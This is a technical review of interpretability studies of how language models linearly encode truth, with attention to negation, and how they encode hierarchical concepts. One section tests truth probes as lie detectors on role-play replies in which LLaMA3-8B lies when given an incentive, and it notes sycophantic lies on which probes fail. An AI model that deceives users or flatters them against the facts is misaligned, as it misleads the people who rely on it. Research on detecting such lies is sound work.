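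A probe that had learned nothing relevant to negated statements would have scored about 50% on them, so the lower scores suggest that the probes had learned a feature that tends to reverse under negation. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative facts themselves to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences, such as "true and contains no negation". Because these probes were nonlinear networks, the results don't show whether truth has a direction in the activations, or how any such direction changes with negation.

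Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for truth directions in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They swapped activations between prompts and found that a statement's truth affects the model's verdict mainly through the activations at the statement's last word and the full stop. They then plotted the top principal components of the activations for statements of the form "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and for their negations.

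In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis from false to true for affirmative statements pointed the opposite way to the axis for negated ones. The two were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and lined up in later layers. This is direct evidence that the relation between the truth directions of two sentence types can change from layer to layer, although Marks and Tegmark judged the alignment from plots and reported no angles.

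They suggest that two features are involved, truth and possibly close association, which links "Beijing" with "China" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Association goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can use either feature. Training on both kinds of statement should cancel the association. As expected, adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer to other datasets, mostly because the probes then worked on negated statements about Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") correctly classified over 95% of affirmative statements about Spanish words.

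Experiments that changed the model's verdicts gave less clear results. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the mean activations for true and false city statements and added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this closed 77% of the gap between the verdicts on false and true statements, and 85% when the direction was computed from negated statements as well. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text, fitted without truth labels, closed 70%. And when the direction was computed from number comparisons, including the opposite statements reduced the effect from 71% to 26%. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence that some influential direction transfers between topics than that truth in particular does.

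### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into a model that can be fitted to activations. They call a statement's status as affirmative or negated its polarity. For statement j in dataset i, the model is

a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here a_ij is the activation and μ_i is the dataset's average activation, which accounts for the dataset's topic and wording. The truth label τ_ij is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p_i is +1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

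The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", since the second is both false and negated. It is −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P tracks whether the sentence would be true without any "not", which is close to the association that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

Bürger and colleagues choose t_G and t_P by least squares, minimising the total squared distance between the actual activations and the model's predictions. If every dataset contributes equally many true and false statements, and the two polarities are balanced as well, the solution reduces to averages. Let t_A be half the difference in means for affirmative statements, averaged over topics, and let t_N be the same quantity for negated statements. Then

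t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2

Rearranging gives t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. The affirmative direction t_A is a mixture of t_G and t_P, and whether it works on negated statements depends on which of the two is longer. The dot product of t_A and t_N is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G has length 1 and is perpendicular to t_P, three cases follow.

| Length of t_P | Cosine of t_A and t_N | Affirmative direction applied to negated statements | Matching layers in LLaMA-2-13B |
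|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | calls true statements false | early |
| 1 | 0 | cannot separate them | around layer 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | works, with a smaller margin | later |

The plane is span(t_G, t_P) in all three cases. The rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw could therefore have happened within a fixed plane, as the t_G component grew relative to the t_P component. The plane itself could equally have moved, and plots made separately at each layer can't show which happened.

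Two sentence types give two directions, and any two directions that aren't parallel span a plane, so a successful fit alone can't prove that a two-dimensional subspace is shared. The claim is substantive only if the same two directions work for every topic and adding more sentence types doesn't require a third.

### How much of the truth signal lies in the plane

To test this, Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics: the locations of cities, Spanish words, symbols of chemical elements, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. They also negated the statements in each of these six datasets, which gave them twelve in total. Their main model was the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They read its activations at the final token of each statement in layer 12, where true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each class.

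When the directions were fitted on five topics and tested on the sixth, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as expected under the two-dimensional model. Both directions transfer well across topics, but these results don't measure how much of each topic's truth signal lies in the plane they span.

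Bürger and colleagues addressed that question with principal component analysis. They first subtracted each dataset's average from its activations to remove topic and wording, then averaged the true and the false statements separately to remove variation unrelated to truth. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance among the resulting averages. When negated statements were included, the first two components together explained more than 60%. The same two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

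The paper gives no null baseline for the 60%, but a simple one follows from the procedure. If a dataset contains equally many true and false statements, subtracting its overall average makes the averages of the true and false statements exact opposites. Each dataset therefore contributes only one direction, and twelve datasets contribute at most twelve. If all twelve were perpendicular and equally long, two components would explain 2/12 of the variance, or about 17%. For the six affirmative datasets, one component would explain 1/6, also about 17%.

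Other arrangements without a shared plane would raise this figure. If each topic had its own direction and reversed it under negation, there would be only six directions, and two components would explain 33% of the variance. If all twelve directions were perpendicular but two were twice as long as the rest, those two would explain 8/18, or 44%, because variance grows with the square of length. The reported share is higher than all of these values. Shuffling the truth labels within each dataset and repeating the analysis would have given a better null, because the shuffled data keep the uneven spread of real activations.

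The same percentage also measures overlap. It is the average share of the twelve directions' squared length that lies in the plane, with longer directions counting for more. A typical dataset's truth direction therefore lies within about 39° of the plane, with up to 40% of its squared length outside it. This somewhat overstates the overlap, because each dataset helped determine the plane it is compared with.

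Bürger and colleagues also compared the principal components with the fitted directions. The first component had a cosine of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had a cosine of 0.97 with t_P. This is a consistency check rather than a replication, since both methods summarise the same differences between true and false averages. Because principal components are ordered by variance, the first component's match with t_G also suggests that the general part of these differences was the longer one at this layer.

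### Transfer to compound sentences, German and lies

Adding other sentence types is the more important test of dimensionality. Bürger and colleagues joined pairs of statements with "and" or "or", and translated the first 50 statements of each dataset, along with their negations, into German. Including these sentences in the principal component analysis produced no prominent third component.

The transfer results supported the same conclusion. A single direction fitted on affirmative statements about cities worked on affirmative scientific statements but failed on negated statements. Adding negated city statements to the training data made the direction work on negated statements too, and it better separated true from false compound sentences. Adding compound sentences as well helped little. A classifier based on t_G, fitted only on simple English statements, was a few percentage points less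 accurate in German than in English.

Number comparisons behaved differently. True and false statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along t_G but not along t_P, and the same held for statements with "smaller". Bürger and colleagues infer that the model doesn't always sort statements into affirmative and negated. The association reading also fits, because no two numbers belong together the way a city and its country do. Under either reading, the finding favours t_G and t_P over t_A and t_N as the axes of the plane.

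Datasets that share a direction may still need different thresholds for separating true from false statements. The principal component analysis removes each dataset's average, but a working classifier has to account for a threshold that shifts with topic and polarity. The proposed classifier therefore adjusts the threshold using a third vector, which separates negated from affirmative statements. It still misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, although every true city statement scored higher along t_G than every false one.

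The most ambitious test used role-played conversations, such as one in which an estate agent is asked about pests in a house with termites. LLaMA3-8B generated 208 replies, which the first author sorted by hand into truthful replies, lies and unclear cases. The classifiers, trained only on simple statements, reached the following accuracies on the 104 unambiguous replies.

| Classifier | Statements on new topics | Replies in role-play |
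|---|---|---|
| Based on t_G, with adjusted threshold | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Contrast-consistent search learns from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. The difference in means does nearly as well as the main classifier because, on balanced data, the dataset averages cancel and leave exactly 2t_G. The two classifiers therefore differ mainly in how they set the threshold.

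The role-play result is weaker evidence of a general truth direction than the accuracy suggests. The model lied mostly when its instructions gave it a reason to, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the incentive rather than the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked the honest replies the model gave despite an incentive to lie. The classifier got 82% of them right, but there were only six. Its accuracy fell to 59% on ambiguous lies. Later studies found that truth probes failed on other tasks and on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

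### What remains after erasing the plane

To test the plane, Bürger and colleagues also projected span(t_G, t_P) out of the training activations and fitted a new truth direction to what was left. The new direction is orthogonal to the plane, so it picks up no signal along t_G or t_P, even when applied to intact activations.

True and false statements about cities remained separable after the plane was erased. Bürger and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within one topic, because the direction learned from the city statements failed on other topics. This fits a shared plane surrounded by topic-specific directions, and it explains why they balanced the topics when fitting t_G. By the test of erasure, though, truth isn't confined to the plane. In multilingual BERT, gender probes likewise transferred between languages, but erasure of the gender subspaces did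 not.

However, when the training data also included conjunctions about cities, the direction found outside span(t_G, t_P) worked again on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Different topics must therefore share some truth-related structure outside that plane, at least for compound sentences. Bürger and colleagues consider this structure minor because t_G already separates true compound sentences from false ones well and no third component stands out.

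However, low variance is a poor reason to dismiss a direction. A direction that explains little of the variance among averages can still separate two classes well if the activations hardly vary along it for other reasons, because separation depends on the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. The paper's discussion is more careful than its introduction, describing the truth subspace as "at least" two-dimensional and noting that other statements may reveal further structure.

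### What "universal" covers

Bürger and colleagues repeated the analysis on five other models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. They found a plane that separates true from false statements in each model, and they call the representation universal in this sense. They fitted a new plane for every model, and directions cannot be compared between models because their activations have no common coordinates. The finding therefore shows that the arrangement recurs, but it does not show whether the planes span the same subspace.

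The paper also does not establish that the plane is stable across layers, because it does not compare planes fitted at different layers. It fits the plane for each model only at the layer with the greatest separation, for instance layer 14 in LLaMA2-13B, 13 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Gemma-7B.

A topic with an affirmative and a negated dataset has two truth directions, which span a plane. The most direct test of sharing between topics would compare these planes, but the paper doesn't report the principal angles between them either. The share of explained variance allows a rough guess at the overlap. Suppose each topic's directions have 60% of their squared length in the common plane and agree completely there, while the other 40% is unrelated between topics. Suppose also that the affirmative and negated directions are perpendicular. The cosine between matching directions from two topics is then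 0.6, and the overlap of the two planes is 0.6², or 0.36.

An overlap of 0.36 would be about 740 times the random value of 2/4,096, but far below the value of 1 for identical planes. Bürger and colleagues don't report how much separate estimates of the same plane would overlap, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall would be noise. They also didn't intervene on the plane, so their results don't show whether the model uses it to produce its answers.

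### How a truth direction could arise in training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth direction helps a model trained only to predict text because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one can improve predictions about the next statement. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, 2.09% of the events with a definite label were marked as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent.

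Ravfogel and colleagues built this pattern into artificial data. Each sequence has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Knowing which case applies reduces the prediction loss on the second attribute by up to the entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even with ρ at 0.99, a one-layer transformer learned to encode which case applied. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false sequences until about batch 7,500.

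In a simplified version of the network, they traced how the encoding works:

1. The subject adds a vector for the attribute that the model has memorised for it and subtracts a vector for itself.
2. The attribute adds a vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts a vector for itself.
3. If the two match, these contributions partly cancel and their sum is short. If they don't match, the sum is longer.
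4. The normalisation step rescales activations to a fixed length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. It also amplifies the prediction after a true statement, making the model more confident in what it has memorised.

Without normalisation, no linear probe can separate the two cases in this network. The mechanism shows one way a linear truth encoding can arise from memorised facts, but it explains t_P more directly than t_G. It compares an expected attribute with the observed one, which amounts to checking the claim inside the sentence. The artificial data contain no negation, so the two directions would be indistinguishable in them. To obtain t_G, a model would have to combine the result of this comparison with the word "not".

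Ravfogel and colleagues also leave the sharing between topics unexplained. They trained larger transformers on real factual statements and again saw memorisation followed by a linear encoding, but they used one relation at a time, such as where a person works, and left generalisation between relations to future work. They don't expect the exact mechanism to hold in a full-sized model, but they confirmed in LLaMA3-8B that context matters as the hypothesis predicts. Placing two false statements before a sentence, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely.

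### A re-test in a smaller model

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), independent researcher Francesco Vicidomini repeated the polarity test in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model from a different family. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and tested the directions on facts left out of the fit. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements above true ones. The general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

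The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If the two are equally long, their dot product implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Vicidomini also took the differences between true and false versions of each fact and mixed the two polarities without labelling them. Consistent with the first result, the first component of these differences had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In LLaMA3-8B, the first component had matched t_G instead. Both models have a general and a polarity-sensitive part, but the relative size of these parts seems to differ, and so does how much negation harms a probe trained on affirmative statements.

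Choosing the best of many layers inflates the result, because some layer will do well by luck. Bürger and colleagues didn't address this problem, but Vicidomini used a permutation test that randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs, reran the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and recorded the best score. Over 200 permutations, the best scores averaged 0.588 rather than 0.5, and none reached the real score of 0.938. The permutation test covered only a single truth axis on affirmative statements, not the polarity test. But Vicidomini chose the layer for the polarity test using affirmative data, so layer selection is unlikely to explain the reversal on negated statements.

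Vicidomini's other results suggest that affirmative statements alone may need more than one direction. On 45 pairs of common facts, the single axis scored 0.938 and a full linear probe scored 0.989. On a mixture of two datasets, one of varied factual statements and one built around common misconceptions, the axis scored 0.638 and the full probe 0.841. This gap doesn't show how many dimensions are needed, because the mixture is harder and the probe may exploit differences in format. But if the truth direction varies with the subject matter, as Vicidomini argues, a plane with one axis for truth and one for polarity doesn't capture that variation.

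## Hierarchical concepts and the dispute over their orthogonality, 2024–2026

Most nouns, unlike two-pole concepts such as gender and truth, name categories that sit inside larger categories: a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. If a model represents "dog" as "animal" plus some further detail, then the vectors for all animals share a component. In 2024 researchers derived an exact geometry for such hierarchies and reported finding it in a trained model. Critics replied that random words show the same geometry. Researchers later moved from the output layer to the intermediate layers and asked whether models use the same subspace for hierarchies in geography, biology and the professions.

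### Concepts as vectors in the output layer

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study only the last step of a language model, in which the final activation becomes a probability for each possible next token. The unembedding matrix holds one vector γ(y) for every token y. The model takes the dot product of each with the final activation λ(x) of the text x, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities:

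P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), regardless of the text.

Whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles. Suppose we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose. The dot products between activations and tokens stay the same, so the model behaves the same, but the angles between token vectors can change. For any two vectors that aren't parallel, some choice of A makes them perpendicular.

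Park and two of the co-authors had earlier proposed a "causal" inner product. It makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular whenever a speaker can vary them independently, as with the sex of a person and the language of the sentence. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding matrix:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Whitening subtracts the average token vector and rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in every direction. Activations and tokens then share one space, so the vector that steers the output from male to female words should also point from "king" to "queen".

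### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to "mammal minus animal"

The derivation starts from the premise that adding the vector for a concept such as "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another.

1. Let ℓ_animal be that vector. The odds between "dog" and "eagle" must stay fixed when we add it, and so must the odds between "rock" and "car". Its dot product must therefore have one value for all animal words and another for all other words. Moving the origin makes the second value 0. Call the first b_animal, and give ℓ_animal that length.
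2. The same reasoning gives a vector ℓ_mammal, whose dot product is b_mammal with "dog" and 0 with both "eagle" and "rock".
3. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has a dot product of b_mammal − b_animal with "dog", −b_animal with "eagle" and 0 with "rock". Adding it shifts probability from other animals to mammals, so it represents a choice that arises only among animals.
4. By step 1, ℓ_animal must leave every choice among animals alone. Under the causal inner product, a vector leaves a concept alone if it is perpendicular to that concept's vector. Hence ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

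Steps 1 to 3 follow from the softmax and the definition of a concept vector. Step 4 also needs the causal inner product, because that step uses the same vector both as something to add to an activation and as a difference between words.

The same argument applies one level down, so ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal is perpendicular to ℓ_mammal. It is also perpendicular to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. The vector for "dog" is then a sum of three mutually perpendicular pieces:

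ℓ_dog = ℓ_animal + (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) + (ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal)

More specific concepts should have longer vectors, by the Pythagorean theorem. If ℓ_animal has length 3 and the perpendicular component added for mammals has length 4, ℓ_mammal has length 5 and its cosine with ℓ_animal is 0.6. The contrast between birds and mammals, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, should also be perpendicular to ℓ_animal and to the contrast between animals and plants.

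For a category with several members, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, Park and colleagues consider the shape whose corners are the members' vectors. At a 2024 workshop, they first claimed that these shapes are simplices (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on), provided that there is a text for every possible division of probability among the members. In the version published in 2025, they describe the shapes more generally as polytopes.

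### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by meaning, from general to specific. Park and colleagues estimated a concept vector for each of the 593 noun and 364 verb categories in WordNet that have at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048-dimensional vectors and about 256,000 tokens. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions along which the category's words have a high average value and vary little.

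They first tested whether concept vectors exist. They fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out words' scores also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that most WordNet categories have their own direction in the unembedding space.

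An intervention gave a similar result on average. Adding the normalised contrast between plants and animals changed the log-odds between a plant word and an animal word by 5.13, but those between a mammal and a reptile by only −0.06. However, the theory predicts no change for any mammal–reptile pair, and the standard deviation across these pairs was 1.22. A shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the concept vector and the difference between two token vectors, so the intervention is not independent evidence about the model's behaviour.

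The main test measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, as predicted. The researchers reported largely similar findings for LLaMA-3-8B.

### The objection from random categories

Golechha and colleagues objected in two blog posts. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), they reported that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random, nonsensical categories formed simplices as readily as real ones, and pairs of opposites were nearly perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), they obtained the polytopes for animal categories from an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers. They concluded that the main results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

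The objection is convincing for the simplices. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any k points in general position form a simplex with k corners. A few arbitrary vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost always in general position. A simplex is informative only if new words from each category fall near the right corner. The test on held-out words checks this, and random categories fail it.

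The strength of the argument about whitening depends on the number of vectors. If the rows of a matrix X are N centred token vectors, then after whitening, the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens equals N·P, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the projection onto the column space of X.

- If N is at most d + 1, where d is the dimension, and the vectors are in general position, P no longer depends on what the vectors were (with a pseudo-inverse where XᵀX has no inverse). Every pair has a cosine of −1/(N − 1). Whitening turns any 1,000 words into a regular simplex whose corners are almost perpendicular, whatever the model has learned about them.
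- If N is much larger than d, as in Gemma, individual pairs can keep a high cosine, so "dog" can stay close to "cat". But because P² = P, the squared entries in each row of P sum to the diagonal entry. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, the average squared cosine between different tokens is (N − d)/((N − 1)d), or almost exactly 1/d.

In the second case, whitening forces the typical pair of token vectors to be as close to perpendicular as random vectors. A typical cosine in Gemma would be about 0.02 even if the original token vectors all lay in a narrow cone. Low cosines between unrelated concepts after whitening are therefore not evidence about language.

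But the near-orthogonality of unrelated vectors explains only some of the predictions. Suppose "animal", "mammal" and "bird" were unrelated, mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length. "Animal" would be perpendicular to "bird minus mammal", so that prediction is trivial in the way Golechha and colleagues describe. The prediction that contrasts at different levels are perpendicular would also hold trivially. The central prediction, that "animal" is perpendicular to "mammal minus animal", would fail. Their cosine would be −0.71, because the "animal" vector is subtracted in the difference. For the cosine to be 0, the "mammal" vector must equal the "animal" vector plus a component perpendicular to it.

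Park and colleagues ran a version of this check. When they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from 0. Their theory also predicts that opposites will be nearly perpendicular. In it, "happy" and "sad" have separate vectors, each with a dot product of 0 with the other's words, and the difference between the two vectors represents the opposition. However, whitening alone may also make opposites nearly perpendicular.

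### Nested sets and the split data

A child vector can also contain its parent because the two come partly from the same data. In WordNet, for example, every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors while leaving the lists of words intact, and the parent was still perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. Shuffling had removed the link between the vectors and the words' meanings, so the orthogonality did not depend on meaning, as the critics had said.

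A simplified calculation shows why. It uses plain averages as concept vectors instead of discriminant analysis, and assumes that the shuffled word vectors are perpendicular with length 1. If the parent has 200 words and the child has 100 of them, the squared length of the parent's average is 1/200. The dot product between the two averages is 100/(200 × 100), or 1/200, since only the 100 shared words contribute. The dot product between the parent's average and the difference of the two averages is therefore exactly 0, so nesting alone produces the predicted geometry.

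To break the nesting, Park and colleagues drew 70% of the words for each category separately, so that a word could help estimate "mammal" without helping estimate "animal". In the simplified case, the parent now has 140 words and the child 70, with about 49 in common. The dot product between the averages is still 49/(140 × 70) = 0.005, but the parent's squared length has risen to 1/140, or 0.0071. The cosine between the parent and the difference becomes −0.24. With a parent three times the size of the child, it would be −0.19. Park and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed near 0.

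The orthogonality in Gemma isn't only an effect of nested word lists or high dimension, because shuffled categories with the same lists and number of dimensions no longer show it. The split would be useful in other studies too, since any two concept subspaces estimated from overlapping examples will look more alike than they are.

It is less clear that the result supports the theory behind the prediction. With real words, the cosine stays near 0 partly because the words in a category share a component that is large relative to the sampling error. Using averages, if "animal" consists of equally many birds and mammals, with group averages b and m, then the average for animals is (b + m)/2, and its dot product with "bird minus animal" is (|b|² − |m|²)/4. This is 0 whenever b and m have the same length, regardless of the angle between them. A category made of two equally tight clusters would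 therefore pass the test even if the model had no notion of hierarchy. Park and colleagues use a different estimator, so the calculation applies only roughly to their test, but it suggests that the test can't easily distinguish their account from a simpler one based on clusters of similar words.

### The same pattern from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, work out such an account. They start from how often two words appear near each other in text. If P_i and P_j are the frequencies of two words and P_ij is the frequency with which they occur together, the statistic

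M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

is positive when the words occur together more often than their separate frequencies imply. On average it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For their example, a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235·d) at distance d, so each further step removes about 71% of what remains.

The coordinates of older word embeddings such as word2vec come approximately from the leading eigenvectors of M, so Nava and Wyart could predict the geometry from the curve alone. In a symmetrical tree of organisms, swapping two sibling branches leaves every distance unchanged, so the eigenvectors must follow the branches. The first eigenvector depends only on how general a word is. The next gives opposite signs to plants and animals, and the ones after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.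 Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before finer ones as long as the statistic is positive and falls with distance.

To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the subspace spanned by the leading k eigenvectors of the actual dot-product matrix and the one predicted by the theory. Random subspaces have an expected overlap of k/15 because the space has one dimension per word, and at k = 15 the overlap is always 1. Both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B scored well above trees with shuffled words. The conclusions for Gemma held with and without whitening, so the tree-like arrangement doesn't depend on the step critics had focused on.

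Nava and Wyart then applied the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues, including the 70% split, to artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines were again close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. Cosines near 0 are expected from the calculation with two clusters, because siblings in a symmetrical tree have the same distances to everything else, so their averages have equal lengths. For single words, however, the fitted curve gives a cosine of about −0.6 between the vector for "animal" and the vector for "bird" minus "animal". The orthogonality is therefore a property of vectors estimated from whole categories of words.

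Nava and Wyart call the geometry real and robust, so they disagree with the claim that it is trivial. They reject the need for a mechanism specific to hierarchies and regard the orthogonality as approximate rather than exact. They have shown that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but it is harder to say whether it is the cause in Gemma, because the theory covers word2vec and not the training of a transformer. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since a model that predicts text well has to reproduce the statistics of text.

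Neither account provides much evidence on whether a concept subspace is shared across contexts or layers. A token has the same unembedding vector in every sentence, and Park and colleagues note that their whitening applies only to the final layer. Their result does imply a kind of sharing between concepts, because the vectors for all animals contain the same "animal" component. Researchers had to look at activations to find out whether hierarchies share anything across subject areas.

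### Five hierarchies in the intermediate layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. Some entity names span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, who falls under "baseball player" and, one level up, "athlete". They kept only the facts a model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, and held out whole branches for evaluation. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

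The method approximates what the model does between reading a name and predicting its parent:

1. Given a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", take the activation s at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer and the activation o for the parent, "Japan", in another.
2. Approximate the step from child to parent by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W is the average of the model's own derivatives, which record how a small change in s changes the later activation. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has a separate map.
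3. Run the map backwards, using an inverse of limited rank, to turn each parent's activation into a direction in the space of the children. Averaging over examples and scaling to length one gives a concept vector for "part of Japan".

Accuracy is the share of test names whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. Causality is the share of interventions that succeed. To move Paris to Germany, for example, the researchers subtract the vector for "part of France" from the activation of "Paris" at every layer and add the one for "part of Germany". The intervention succeeds if Germany becomes more likely than France. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B are below, alongside those of a support vector machine that had seen some of the test data.

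| Domain | Accuracy | Accuracy of support vector machine | Causality | Causality of support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The interventions worked less well in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models. On the examples that all four models knew, their causality scores in this model ranged from 0.12 for organisms and research topics to 0.55 for locations, even though the model's accuracy was at least 0.58 in every domain. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind this model's predictions may not be linear.

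To estimate the rank of the subspace, they varied the rank of the inverse map and found that accuracy and causality peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. This is far more than the one or two dimensions proposed for sentiment or truth, but the subspace also has to represent more categories. The locations include 263 country-level categories, whose vectors would need 262 dimensions by themselves if they formed a simplex. The measured rank may therefore reflect the number of categories as much as the way the model represents hierarchy.

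### Different directions in each domain

Sakata and colleagues tested sharing between domains in three ways, with mixed results. When they trained the linear map in one domain and used it in another, accuracy remained fairly high for many pairs of domains, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs the interventions almost never worked. Some of what helps identify a name's parent therefore carries over between domains, but most of what changes the model's answer does not.

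Such a split between reading and steering is possible because a concept vector classifies a name correctly whenever it has a larger dot product with the name's activation than the competing vectors do. A small useful component can be enough for this, as long as the rest of the vector adds little that favours the wrong parent. Steering adds the whole vector, so if most of it lies in directions that later layers don't respond to in the new domain, the edit changes the activation but not the answer. The accuracy figures would be easier to interpret alongside those for a random map of the same rank, since the activations of "Osaka" and "Japan" may be similar enough for even a poor map to achieve some accuracy.

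The third test compares the subspaces directly. Sakata and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to each map W and keep the leading right singular vectors, the directions in the child's activation that most affect the parent's. The overlap between pairs of maps was consistently lower across domains than within them, which agrees with the failure of the interventions.

At rank 200 the chance level is about 0.05, a hundred times the value for two planes. Lower overlap across domains supports the claim that the most influential directions are mostly specific to each domain, but the domains may still have something in common.

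This may not be a single concept changing its subspace with context. The map for locations has to distinguish Japan from China, and the map for organisms has to distinguish whales from bats. These are different concepts, and a model would have little reason to represent them along the same directions. A more plausible shared concept is something more abstract, such as the relation between a thing and its category or a category's level in the hierarchy. A subspace for level alone might need only a few dimensions, so sharing it would barely change an overlap averaged over 200 dimensions.

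### Similar shapes along different directions

Sakata and colleagues looked for that abstract structure in how the concept vectors were arranged. In plots of the leading principal components, location vectors clustered by continent, and within a continent the first two components often separated the levels of the hierarchy. The other domains looked similar.

This similarity is hard to measure because concepts in one domain need not have counterparts in another, as with Japan and biology. The usual measures of shape compare distances between matched items, so the researchers used persistent homology, which needs no matching. This method expands a ball around each concept vector, all at the same rate, and records the radii at which separate clusters merge and at which loops form and fill in. The distance between two domains, a Wasserstein distance, is the smallest overall difference that can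 be achieved by pairing the entries in their records. The records depend only on distances between points, so rotating a domain into entirely different directions leaves them unchanged.

The average distance between two hierarchical domains in Llama 3.1 8B was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline without a hierarchy. The baselines included random vectors, as well as nouns from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and the Brown Corpus, a general sample of American English. To keep the number of points comparable, the researchers gave each baseline the median size of the hierarchical domains.

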